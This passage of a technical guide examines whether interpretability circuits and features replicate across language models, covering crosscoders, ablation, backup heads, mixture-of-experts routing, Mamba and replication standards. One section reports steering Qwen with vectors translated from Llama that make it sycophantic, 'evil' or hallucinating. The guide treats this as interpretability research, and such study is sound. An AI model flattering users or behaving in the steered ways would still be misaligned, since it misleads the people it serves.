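2. Turn the next token from each model back into text. If the texts match, pair the two activations.
3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever text is shorter and compare again.
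4. Once the texts match, pair the activations at the last token of each group and move on.

For example, suppose model A has "1989" as one token and model B has "198" followed by "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and finds no match. Model B's text is shorter, so the algorithm adds "9", and the two texts now match. It then pairs model A's activation at "1989" with model B's at "9". This is the first position where model B has processed the whole number, so both models are predicting the text that follows it.

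Llama 3 splits "1989" into "198" and "9", while Qwen splits it into four single digits. The algorithm would therefore pair Llama's "198" with Qwen's "8", and Llama's "9" with Qwen's final "9". It discards Qwen's activations at "1" and the first "9".

For Llama and Qwen, the alignment algorithm reached the end of 992 of 1,000 samples of web text and chat (99.2%). Seven of the eight failures were chats, and six contained special characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. When the algorithm fails, it keeps the pairs found so far and drops the rest of the sample. The text almost always lines up, but the two models' activations may still contain different information. For example, one model may combine the digits of a number at the last token, while the other does so at a later word.

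Skipping start tokens and whitespace also limits which claims a crosscoder can test. In addition, training excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the batch median, because the norms of Qwen's first-position activations were up to ten times the median. These choices make training more stable, but the dictionary is poorly suited to studying heads that attend to the first token.

### Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B

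Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder on 100 million aligned activation pairs from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Half the text came from the web and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 200 active per token. They reserved 5% of the features for each model and let the two models share the other 90%. The crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard crosscoder.

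Collecting the activations for each pair of models took about 24 hours on three H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one H100. The paper counts five crosscoders but describes at least seven. With seven, the total for its two pairs of models would be about 310 GPU-hours, less than half of what the ACDC pipeline used for five small Pythia models. Describing the features also took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

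To check that the shared features lined up, the researchers took a direction from Llama that makes it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees too readily. They had found this direction without using the crosscoder. To translate it, they chose the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions:

v_B = Σ w(i) · d_B(i) / Σ w(i)

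The weight w(i) is the cosine similarity between feature i's Llama direction and the original vector. The researchers then rescaled v_B to the original vector's length. The most similar feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, so the crosscoder had no single feature for sycophancy and the translation had to combine several.

Steering Qwen with the translated vector produced flattering, overly agreeable replies like those from Llama. Translated vectors for evil and hallucinating behaviour gave similar results. The paper calls this strong evidence of alignment, but the evidence consists of sample replies, with no scores and no comparison with other vectors. For hallucination, the most similar features were mostly about formal, corporate or list-like text, so it is unclear what the vector transferred. Someone repeating the experiment could add vectors made from ten random shared features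 and have a judge rate all the replies without knowing which vector produced each one.

### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate test to check whether a feature belonged to only one model. They fitted a linear map between Llama and Qwen, as in model stitching, and translated the feature's direction with it. They then steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5:

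exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer at all. Features reserved for one model in the dedicated design received this score more often than the most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder. Scores for shared features were nearly the same in both designs.

A high score can also result from a bad translation. One Llama feature that scored 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably has some way to represent floating islands. The published formula adds the linear map's offset to the feature's direction. Chen and colleagues leave this offset out. If the code adds it too, every translated feature contains the same extra component. That might explain why Qwen repeats phrases about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples, though steering too hard could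 have the same effect.

The judge was told to ignore incoherent text, so the score can err in the other direction too. In the example of a fully shared feature, Qwen's replies are mostly nonsense that keeps repeating the word "problem". Translating random directions would show how often a score of 1 or 5 occurs by chance.

Further evidence supported the clearest differences between the models. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party changed Qwen's answers on 30 questions about China, but its translation had almost no effect on Llama. The Qwen feature appeared in all five dedicated crosscoders that the researchers trained on Llama and Qwen, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Most features labelled exclusive to one model, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

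Even strong evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions, but it may do so without a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. If an IOI feature turned out to be exclusive to GPT-2 small, the target model might still track repeated names in another form.

### A matched feature is not a matched circuit

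A claim about a feature's role in a circuit is a claim about which components write the feature and which read it. Matching features between models shows only that they fire on similar text or point in corresponding directions. For example, two models could both have a feature for "a name that has appeared before", but only one might use it to choose the indirect object.

Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that increases a later head's attention to the start token, which in effect switches the head off. When they carried the feature over to GPT-2 medium, it did the same to a head there, so its role had transferred. But in GPT-2 medium the feature also reduced attention to the start token, and they could not explain why. Wilam found a related mismatch between the two code models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Their rankings of programming constructs were similar, but only Qwen had a burst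 of activity in layers 2 and 3 for keywords such as "import".

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the connections separately from the features, using path patching to find how Mamba continues a repeated sequence "A B ... A" with B. A transformer's previous-token head combines A and B at the position of B. Mamba combines them one token later, using a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. The model's state in layer 17 then carries the result forward. The algorithm is otherwise much the same. The feature correlations could not have shown this difference in position, which also appeared in an early look at IOI in Mamba.

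For IOI, a researcher who has translated the position signal into the target could test it as follows:

1. Check that the feature's activation changes when the first "John" moves but the names stay the same.
2. Patch the induction and duplicate-token heads and check that the feature changes. This tests its causes.
3. Reverse the feature and check that the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". This tests its effects.
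4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other features of similar size that are active at the same position.

Reversing or removing the feature is a better test than steering with it, because a large push along a direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary IOI prompts.

### Comparing whole circuits of features

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a few features at a time, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. Because the transcoder approximates part of the model's computation, researchers can use it to trace how one feature influences another in a circuit. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several later layers.

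In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended cross-layer transcoders to two models at once. They looked for the circuits behind classes such as "rabbit" in large vision models. They pruned each model's circuit for a class, then kept only the features that appeared in both. These few hundred features gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further.

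Hundreds of other features were available to both models but remained in only one model's circuit after pruning. This is direct evidence that a shared feature can matter for a task in one model but not in the other. The accuracy figures are relative to the full transcoder circuits, so they don't measure how much of the original models' behaviour those circuits capture.

It is unclear how well the method would work for IOI. Transcoders replace MLP blocks, but the central step in the IOI circuit is a change in where the name movers attend. Attribution graphs, which use transcoders to trace the influence of features on a single prompt, usually hold attention patterns fixed. Such a graph can show that a name mover copied "Mary", but not why it attended to "Mary". Path patching would still be needed to test what caused that attention.

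Researchers can use open transcoders to retest findings from closed models. Anthropic had used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers or declines a question about a person. The model tends to decline by default, and features for familiar names suppress that tendency. A retest in Gemma 2 2B used prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the same sentence about an invented Michael Batkin. Activating the 4,697 features unique to the Jordan prompt at twice their usual strength on the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer.

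Those features probably included many for basketball itself, not just for recognising a known person, so the result may not be even a partial replication. Ablating them on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, and ablating the same number of random features lowered it by 29. Another 106 features were active for all three known entities tested and for none of the invented ones, but ablating them had almost no effect. The retest also used the base version of Gemma, which does not decline to answer by default, so it could not test the main part of the claim about Claude.

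## Finding out why a transfer failed

Suppose a researcher searches Llama 3.1 8B for name movers and finds no heads that pass the ablation test. Llama may solve IOI in another way, but a misplaced patch or a backup head would produce the same result. The table lists the possible causes, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest. It's best to check them in order, because an error near the top makes the later tests meaningless.

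| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The target cannot do the task | Run the prompts with no intervention | The logit difference is near zero, or the wrong name often wins |
| Prompts or positions are misaligned | Replace only the repeated name's input vector with the one from the counterfactual | The output differs from the counterfactual run |
| The code patches the wrong place | Replace activations with their own values, then zero all the heads in a layer | The replacement changes the output, or the zeroing does not |
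| The metric hides the effect | Compute accuracy, logit difference and the receiving heads' attention from the same runs | One measure moves while another stays still |
| Other heads compensate | Remove the candidates, then measure every other head again | Some heads matter more than they did before |
| Many components share the work | Remove larger and larger groups, with random groups as controls | Small effects add up, and no head's effect grows when others go |
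| The circuit depends on the prompt | Repeat the experiment on several templates in both models | Changing the template matters as much as changing the model |
| The target uses another algorithm | Use prompts on which the algorithms predict different answers | The target gives the other algorithm's answer on every template |

The test for misaligned positions is exact. If the counterfactual changes only the repeated name, replacing the input vector at that position with the counterfactual's turns the original run into the counterfactual run, so every logit should match to within rounding error.

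A baseline can fail even when the model has the ability being tested. *Architecture, Not Scale* tested Pythia-160M on random sequences with one repeated pair of tokens, and the model's prediction error was 7.7 higher than random guessing would give. Yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that a circuit in the same model copied words from repeated sequences with 92% accuracy. The prompts or the code are therefore a more likely cause of the failure than a missing ability.

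### When the code patches the wrong place

The same parts have different names in different model families. To remove a head, Xu changes the input to a module called `attention.dense` in Pythia and `o_proj` in OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A script that looks for a name the model doesn't have may change nothing and report that no head matters. Zeroing all the heads in a layer will catch this error, but replacing activations with their own values won't, because that leaves the output the same whether or not the patch takes effect.

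A stronger check is to run the procedure on a second model with a published circuit. Pythia-160M is a good choice because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the model's IOI heads by role, and its architecture differs from GPT-2 small's. Code that recovers the circuit in GPT-2 small but misses the published heads in Pythia-160M probably contains an assumption about GPT-2's architecture.

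One such assumption is that each layer runs its heads before its MLP block. GPT-2 small does this, so its residual stream has a state between the two that a script can patch. Pythia runs the two in parallel and has no such state, and moving the patch to the start of the layer also changes the input to the heads. If a head in the source model feeds the MLP block in its own layer, the researcher should look for the same connection to a later layer in Pythia.

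Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and this dependence can serve as a test in a target model that has no published circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed the previous-token heads and measured accuracy on repeated random sequences. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing random heads did not lower it in either model. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 1.3%, so the test is much less informative there. With baselines this low, the correct token's log-probability would be a better measure than accuracy.

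### When other components make up for an ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find backup heads without knowing their role. They measure each head's effect in the intact model, measure it again after removing the candidates, and rank the heads by the difference:

growth = effect after the candidates are gone − effect in the intact model

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Given one known backup and one other head, the growth score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model alone. When three other heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the growth score ranked the backup higher only 40% of the time, so the growth was specific to losing the name movers.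 Gong and colleagues also tested the method on eight models from outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, the heads it selected completed circuits better than random heads did.

It is less clear why other heads compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them are not dormant backups but counterweights, which already oppose the removed component in the intact model. Removing that component also removes the opposition. To test this, they varied the strength λ of the upstream signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. If a component responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

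contribution(λ) = own + γ · λ

For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 normally and +0.5 when the signal is gone. It seems to compensate for the missing signal, although the same rule determines its contribution in both cases. A dormant backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal became weak, and then rise.

In a task that required judging whether statements were true or false, 68 of 81 downstream components in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models had a slope reliably different from zero. The intervention could reach ten heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Seven of them followed the line, all of them counterweights. The other three could still be dormant backups.

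In this account, zero, mean and counterfactual ablation set λ to different values, and the value under zero or mean ablation depends on the model's activations. Two models with the same circuit could therefore seem to compensate by different amounts under the same ablation method. Measuring both models at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and comparing the slopes avoids this.

Normalisation can also look like compensation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the vector's length from 10 to 8, the rescaling makes everything that remains 1.25 times as large, including the contributions of the other name movers. To rule this out, the researcher can hold the scaling factor at its value from the intact run. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to this effect, and Gong and colleagues found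 that freezing the factor made the backup heads stand out more. The effect may be larger in Gemma 2, which also normalises the combined output of each layer's heads before adding it to the stream, so removing one head rescales the others in its layer.

### When patching changes the choice of experts

Patching one layer of a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts later layers choose. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the output. (The lead author is not the Xu who tested IOI in OLMoE.) They replaced experts in one to three layers of a Qwen3.6 and a Gemma 4 model and recorded the change in the score gap between two answers, then repeated the runs while forcing later layers to keep their original experts.

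With the later experts held fixed, the average change was still 91% as large in Qwen and 93% as large in Gemma. Switching experts was therefore a small part of the average effect, but it caused nearly all the error in a gradient-based prediction of it. Holding the experts fixed reduced that error from 0.055 to 0.0002 in Qwen and from 0.12 to 0.001 in Gemma. When the model switches from one expert to another, its output can jump, and the gradients on either side don't predict the jump. Taking 20 gradient samples instead of five barely helped.

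Edge attribution patching also uses gradients, so it could miss edges in a mixture-of-experts target for the same reason, even with many integration steps. The researcher should patch a sample of low-scoring edges directly before concluding that they don't matter. Xu and colleagues replaced experts, not attention heads, so it is unclear how much of the damage from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads came from routing.

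A claim about an MLP block may also need restating in terms of experts. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored parts of the model to see which ones brought back the preference for the right answer:

| Restored part | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral 8x7B, layer 19 |
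|---|---|---|
| Whole block of experts | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Selected expert alone | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| Selected expert compared with other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for about half of the block's effect. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the two active experts together did better than random pairs. A claim that one expert recalls the fact would therefore transfer to Qwen3 but not to Mixtral, while a claim about the whole block would hold in both. Lu and colleagues treat the models as separate case studies, partly because their filters left each model with different prompts.

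### When many components share the work

Ablating a single head can have little effect either because several heads share the work or because another head compensates for the loss. Ablating a second head can distinguish the two. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference. If they only share the work, removing one lowers the difference by 1, and removing a second lowers it by 1 more. If another head compensates, removing the first hardly lowers the difference, and then removing the compensating head lowers it by more than it would have with the first head intact.

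The number of attention heads a model uses for a task depends partly on how it was trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that it used fewer attention connections. Explaining its behavior on one prompt then took nine heads, compared with 61 in the ordinary model. A target model whose circuit is spread over more heads may therefore still run the same algorithm as the original model.

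*Architecture, Not Scale* argues that the attention design largely determines the spread. Qwen2.5's query heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention, while Pythia's do not. The study removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals did 80% of the possible damage:

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall (shared facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
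| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals instead of one. On IOI, removing the top head alone lowered Qwen's logit difference by 90% to 175%. The pattern appears in all three tasks, but there are several reasons to doubt that Qwen's circuits are as concentrated as these numbers suggest.

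A single removal may cover more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. The paper describes its ablation as "value zeroing", and zeroing a shared value removes the output of every query head that uses it. That is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two sizes. The top heads for factual recall support this reading, because each is the first in its group (head 7 of 14, head 6 of 12 and head 0 of 28, counting from zero). If all the heads in a group had identical scores, code would typically report the first. If the ablation did remove whole groups, Qwen's single removal for IOI covers six or seven heads, which is more than it took in Pythia. Removing each query head's output separately in Qwen would settle this.

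Counting heads this way would not explain the much larger gap in factual recall. Some of that gap may come from the prompt format, because Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. The IOI and induction tests used the same format for both families, so format can't explain those results.

In the two larger Qwen models, the top head for both IOI and factual recall is in layer 0, which raises another doubt about the bottleneck. Removing all of that layer's heads lowered factual accuracy by 97% and 93%, but the control heads came from other layers. The ablation may therefore damage the whole model rather than one circuit, as with OLMo 1B's layer-0 heads.

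Pythia's counts also vary with the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on its own larger set. Pythia-160M needed 135 of its 144 heads removed, so the ranking did not isolate a circuit. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and layer layout. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

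### When one model uses different circuits for different prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. The method finds the signals from earlier components that made each important head attend where it did. The paper used 15 sentence templates in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared.

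In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clear groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma 2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small acts as a name mover in both orders but receives different signals in each. When the subject comes first, four heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, which head 9.9 uses to find the name. When "Mary" comes first, it can't be the second item, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Language models wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test, so the grouping is stronger evidence than the descriptions.

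In Pythia-160M, a small change of wording added a step. Head 4.5 acted only on the repeated name when the sentence contained "working at the store", but "commuting to the station" introduced a second "to", which the head also marked. A researcher who used the first wording in one model family and the second in another could mistake this extra step for a difference between the families.

Suppose the researcher patches the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and gets these invented results:

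| Fall in logit difference | "Mary" first | "John" first |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60% | 30% |
| Target model | 58% | 32% |

The full table shows that name order causes nearly all of the difference between the source's 60% with "Mary" first and the target's 32% with "John" first. Someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that the connection is weaker in the target. If the target had scored 58% in both columns, the models would differ in how they respond to name order, which is a narrower claim than saying that the circuit failed to transfer. The test needs several wordings as well as both orders, because varying only name order would miss most of the variation in Pythia-160M.

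Two circuits can use different signals but the same heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues altered the IOI prompt in GPT-2 small by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names repeat (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They traced the circuit again and found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections that carry the second "Mary". A version with "Mary" three times needed 20 extra connections. A claim about head roles would still hold after this change of prompt, but the original list of connections would match only 92% of the first new circuit and 85% of the second.

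The original circuit also scored misleadingly well on the new prompts. Its logit difference was 129% of the full model's with two mentions of "Mary" and 259% with three. This happened because the evaluation ablated every connection outside the circuit, including those that carry the extra mentions of "Mary". The duplicate-token heads then received only the second "John", so the circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. With the extra connections restored, faithfulness was 77% and 78%. A score far above 100% in a target model may therefore mean that the circuit lacks connections that work against the right answer.

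### Testing for another algorithm

Failing to find the source model's heads in the target model is not evidence that the target uses a different algorithm. To test that, the researcher needs prompts on which the possible algorithms produce different outputs, and the altered IOI prompts provide some. The last column shows the logit differences that Nainani and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small.

| Mentions of "Mary" and "John" | Discard repeated names | Pick the rarer name | GPT-2 small |
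|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "Mary" | "Mary" | "Mary" (3.48) |
| 2 and 2 | No prediction | No prediction | "Mary" (2.12) |
| 3 and 2 | No prediction | "John" | "Mary" (1.23) |

When the prompt mentions "Mary" three times, a model that picked the rarer name would answer "John", but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on average. So neither counting names nor discarding repeated ones explains its behaviour. Nainani and colleagues found that previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, which may help the model choose between two repeated names. If the target model preferred "John" on the last prompt, its algorithm would differ from GPT-2 small's, regardless of where its heads were. The algorithm might still differ if the target preferred "Mary", so the researcher would also need to patch the internal signals.

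### Models without attention heads

Claims about head roles can't be tested in Mamba, which uses short convolutions and a running state instead of attention heads. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead makes claims about layers, token positions and parts of a layer. It studies a version of Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which solved about 96% of the paper's prompts.

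They found two-name prompts too easy to be informative, so most of their prompts named three people and then repeated two of the names, leaving the third as the answer. They patched each layer's input at each position and found the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. To see which layers move information between tokens, they blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, but 82% of the sets did not include layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each token separately.

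The table pairs the claims about GPT-2 small with their nearest equivalents in Mamba:

| Claim in GPT-2 small | Test in Mamba | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads record a name at the next token | Patch each part of layer 39's convolution separately | The convolution passes each name one token forward |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeat | Swap the stored form of a name between positions | First mentions are interchangeable, but repeated names have a different form |
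| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | None | Unknown |
| Name movers carry the answer to the last position | Patch layer 39's output at each position | Only the output at the last position matters |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also averaged layer 39's internal representation of each name, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. This changed the answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

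Automated discovery worked in Mamba once it treated whole layers as the units and scored each edge separately at each token position. The circuit it found was 85.2% accurate. Removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the last position lowered accuracy only to 83.8%, which supports the last row of the table.

These results fit an algorithm that marks repeated names and outputs the remaining name, but they don't show how Mamba rejects the repeated names. Earlier layers must do the marking, because layer 39's convolution can't reach back far enough to detect a repeat, but the study did not identify those layers. Most of these results come from three-name prompts, so a fair comparison would run GPT-2 small on the same prompts and patch it by layer and position too.

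## Deciding whether the circuit has replicated

Once a researcher has ruled out technical faults, the target model's results still need a verdict. There is no agreed standard for one, and the same results can pass one standard and fail another. Researchers use four:

| Standard | What the researcher has to show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | Heads in both models have the same attention signature, and ablating them does comparable damage | Whether the heads connect in the same way |
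| Same role graph | Each model has a faithful circuit in which the same roles feed one another | Whether the heads pass on the same information |
| Same internal variables | Swapping a variable between prompts changes both models' answers as one algorithm predicts | Other algorithms that predict the same changes |
| Interpretive equivalence | Variants of the two models differ no more across models than within each model | Which algorithm the models share |

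Xu used the first standard to compare Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Tigges and colleagues used the second to compare the IOI circuit across Pythia models of different sizes. The second standard is harder to meet, because heads with the same role in two circuits can feed into different parts of those circuits.

### Swapping internal variables

The third standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to part of the network's activations. Changing that part must have the same effect on the network's answer as changing the variable has on the algorithm's answer.

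In IOI, one such variable is the repeated name. In the running example its value is "John", so the algorithm outputs "Mary". To test the variable, a researcher replaces the activations thought to hold it with the matching activations from a second prompt, "When Mary and Anna went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If those activations hold the repeated name, the model should now discard "Mary" and output "John". If they hold the answer instead, it should output "Anna". A model that outputs "John" on 190 of 200 such pairs has an interchange accuracy of 95%. The claim replicates if the target reaches a similar accuracy with the same variable, wherever that variable is in the model.

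Whether the circuit counts as replicated depends on how freely the researcher can choose which activations stand for a variable. Sun and Toneva (2026) prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that with no limits on this choice, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent. One reason is that a description with only an input and an output fits both models. Another is that a third network could run both circuits side by side and average their answers, and each circuit would be a valid abstraction of that network.

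The researcher should limit the search in advance, for example to one direction in the residual stream. It also helps to fit the direction on some prompts and test it on others with different wording. Repeating the search in a copy of the model with random weights shows how high the accuracy can get by chance.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva propose the fourth standard, interpretive equivalence. They call a model an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes the model at a chosen level of detail. Two algorithms are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. In practice, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations as the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

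Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure, called Congruity, samples some:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of model A is closer to the other variant of A or to a variant of B. Then do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat this n times and count the comparisons, s, in which the two variants of the same model were closer.

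congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the same model's variants are closer in 11 of them, s/n is 1.1 and congruity is 0.9, so the activations hardly distinguish the two models. If they are closer in 19, s/n is 1.9 and congruity is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting or finding duplicates, and made 100 small transformers for each, with two to six layers and very different widths. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between models with sorting algorithms and models with the other two, so it also reflected partial similarity between algorithms.

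For IOI, they used GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the output of heads outside its known circuit with output from a counterfactual prompt. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. They conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M share an interpretation, and that a researcher therefore needs to interpret only the smaller model.

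This experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the model family. The Pythia models share training data, a tokenizer and an architecture, any of which could make their activations similar. It is also debatable whether congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia should be low. Sun and Toneva treat the two families' circuits as different, but the known differences also appear between models within one family. A better test would use a task that both families solve in the same way and check that congruity between them is high.

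Another of their results adds to this doubt. Within GPT-2, labelling parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with predicting the next word in ordinary text. Two different tasks in one model therefore scored higher than the same task in two families, though the set-ups were not identical. (Congruity with part-of-speech labelling was higher still for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected this because both depend mostly on grammar.)

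The high scores within a family are surprising too. Two variants of Pythia-160M have the same weights, yet a congruity of 0.92 means they were closer to each other than to a different model in only about 54% of comparisons. Replacing the output of so many heads must have changed the activations about as much as switching to a model of another size. With smaller changes, each model's variants would stay closer to each other and congruity would fall, even if the algorithms were the same. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of changes determines the level at which the procedure compares two models.

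The procedure also needs a list of components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva say that testing components one at a time is enough, which takes much less computation than finding a circuit. But backup heads seem unimportant when tested alone, so the list could include heads that matter when removed together.

Their mathematical guarantees bound the distance D between the two sets of implementations:

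D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (c + 1)

Here d is the distance between the models' activations after the best linear map, and Δ is an upper limit on how far their outputs differ. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm, and each δ is the error in converting linearly between a model's layers and its output. The term ω is the error from judging circuits by their activations, and c measures how much a change in the circuit can change those activations.

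Under the first bound, similar activations prove equivalence only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. Each κ is a maximum over every possible implementation, so sampling can only underestimate it.

Under the second bound, very different activations rule out equivalence, but the bound may rarely apply. By definition, one linear map takes one model's layer to its output, and another takes the other model's output to its layer. Chaining these maps gives an error of at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, the same amount the formula subtracts. The bound can therefore exceed zero only if errors build up when the layers are combined. Congruity is best treated as an experimental measure that still needs to be tested across model families.

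### Is each circuit sound on its own?

Comparing two circuits is only useful if each one explains its own model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the properties of an ideal circuit into three strict statistical tests and applies them to two circuits built into a model by hand and four discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits were for IOI, greater-than, continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and completing Python documentation.

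| Test | A circuit passes if | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | After its removal, the remaining model's scores no longer depend on the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any of its edges does more damage than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges added at random | Induction, Python documentation |

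The hand-built circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable, but the IOI circuit failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges without making it less faithful.

Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful to GPT-2 small than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so it is far from arbitrary. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But under counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

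GPT-2 small's IOI circuit fails the equivalence test, so the target model's circuit does no worse if it fails too. The easier tests are more useful for judging replication, provided the random circuits used for comparison have the same relative size in both models.

A circuit passes the strict tests of equivalence and independence unless the data reveal a problem, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure. The source and target should therefore have the same number of prompts.

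### Reporting the match and wording the claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* sets minimum requirements for reporting a replication. The researcher has to name the second model family, say how it differs from the first, state what makes two components count as the same, and compare the result with what would be expected by chance. A result such as "the role graphs overlap by 0.57, against 0.18 for random graphs" meets the last two requirements if the researcher has defined each role.

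One matching criterion the project accepts is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions that two heads write. The comparison makes sense only after the researcher has mapped one model's activation space onto the other's.

Mechanistic Validity also grades the evidence within a single model. Under its *Verdict Anatomy*, a claim is "causally suggestive" if the only evidence is damage from ablation, and "mechanistically supported" only if patching can also restore the behaviour and the researcher has tried at least two kinds of ablation. Its *Dependency Order* recommends reaching "mechanistically supported" before testing other families, since a match with an unproven circuit could be noise. Its *Case Study* of IOI in GPT-2 small rates the causal evidence within that model as only "causally suggestive" and the evidence beyond it as weak.

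Waiting for the higher grade seems too strict for exploratory work, because a failure in a second model can reveal a weakness in the original claim. But it is a sensible condition for announcing that a circuit is general.

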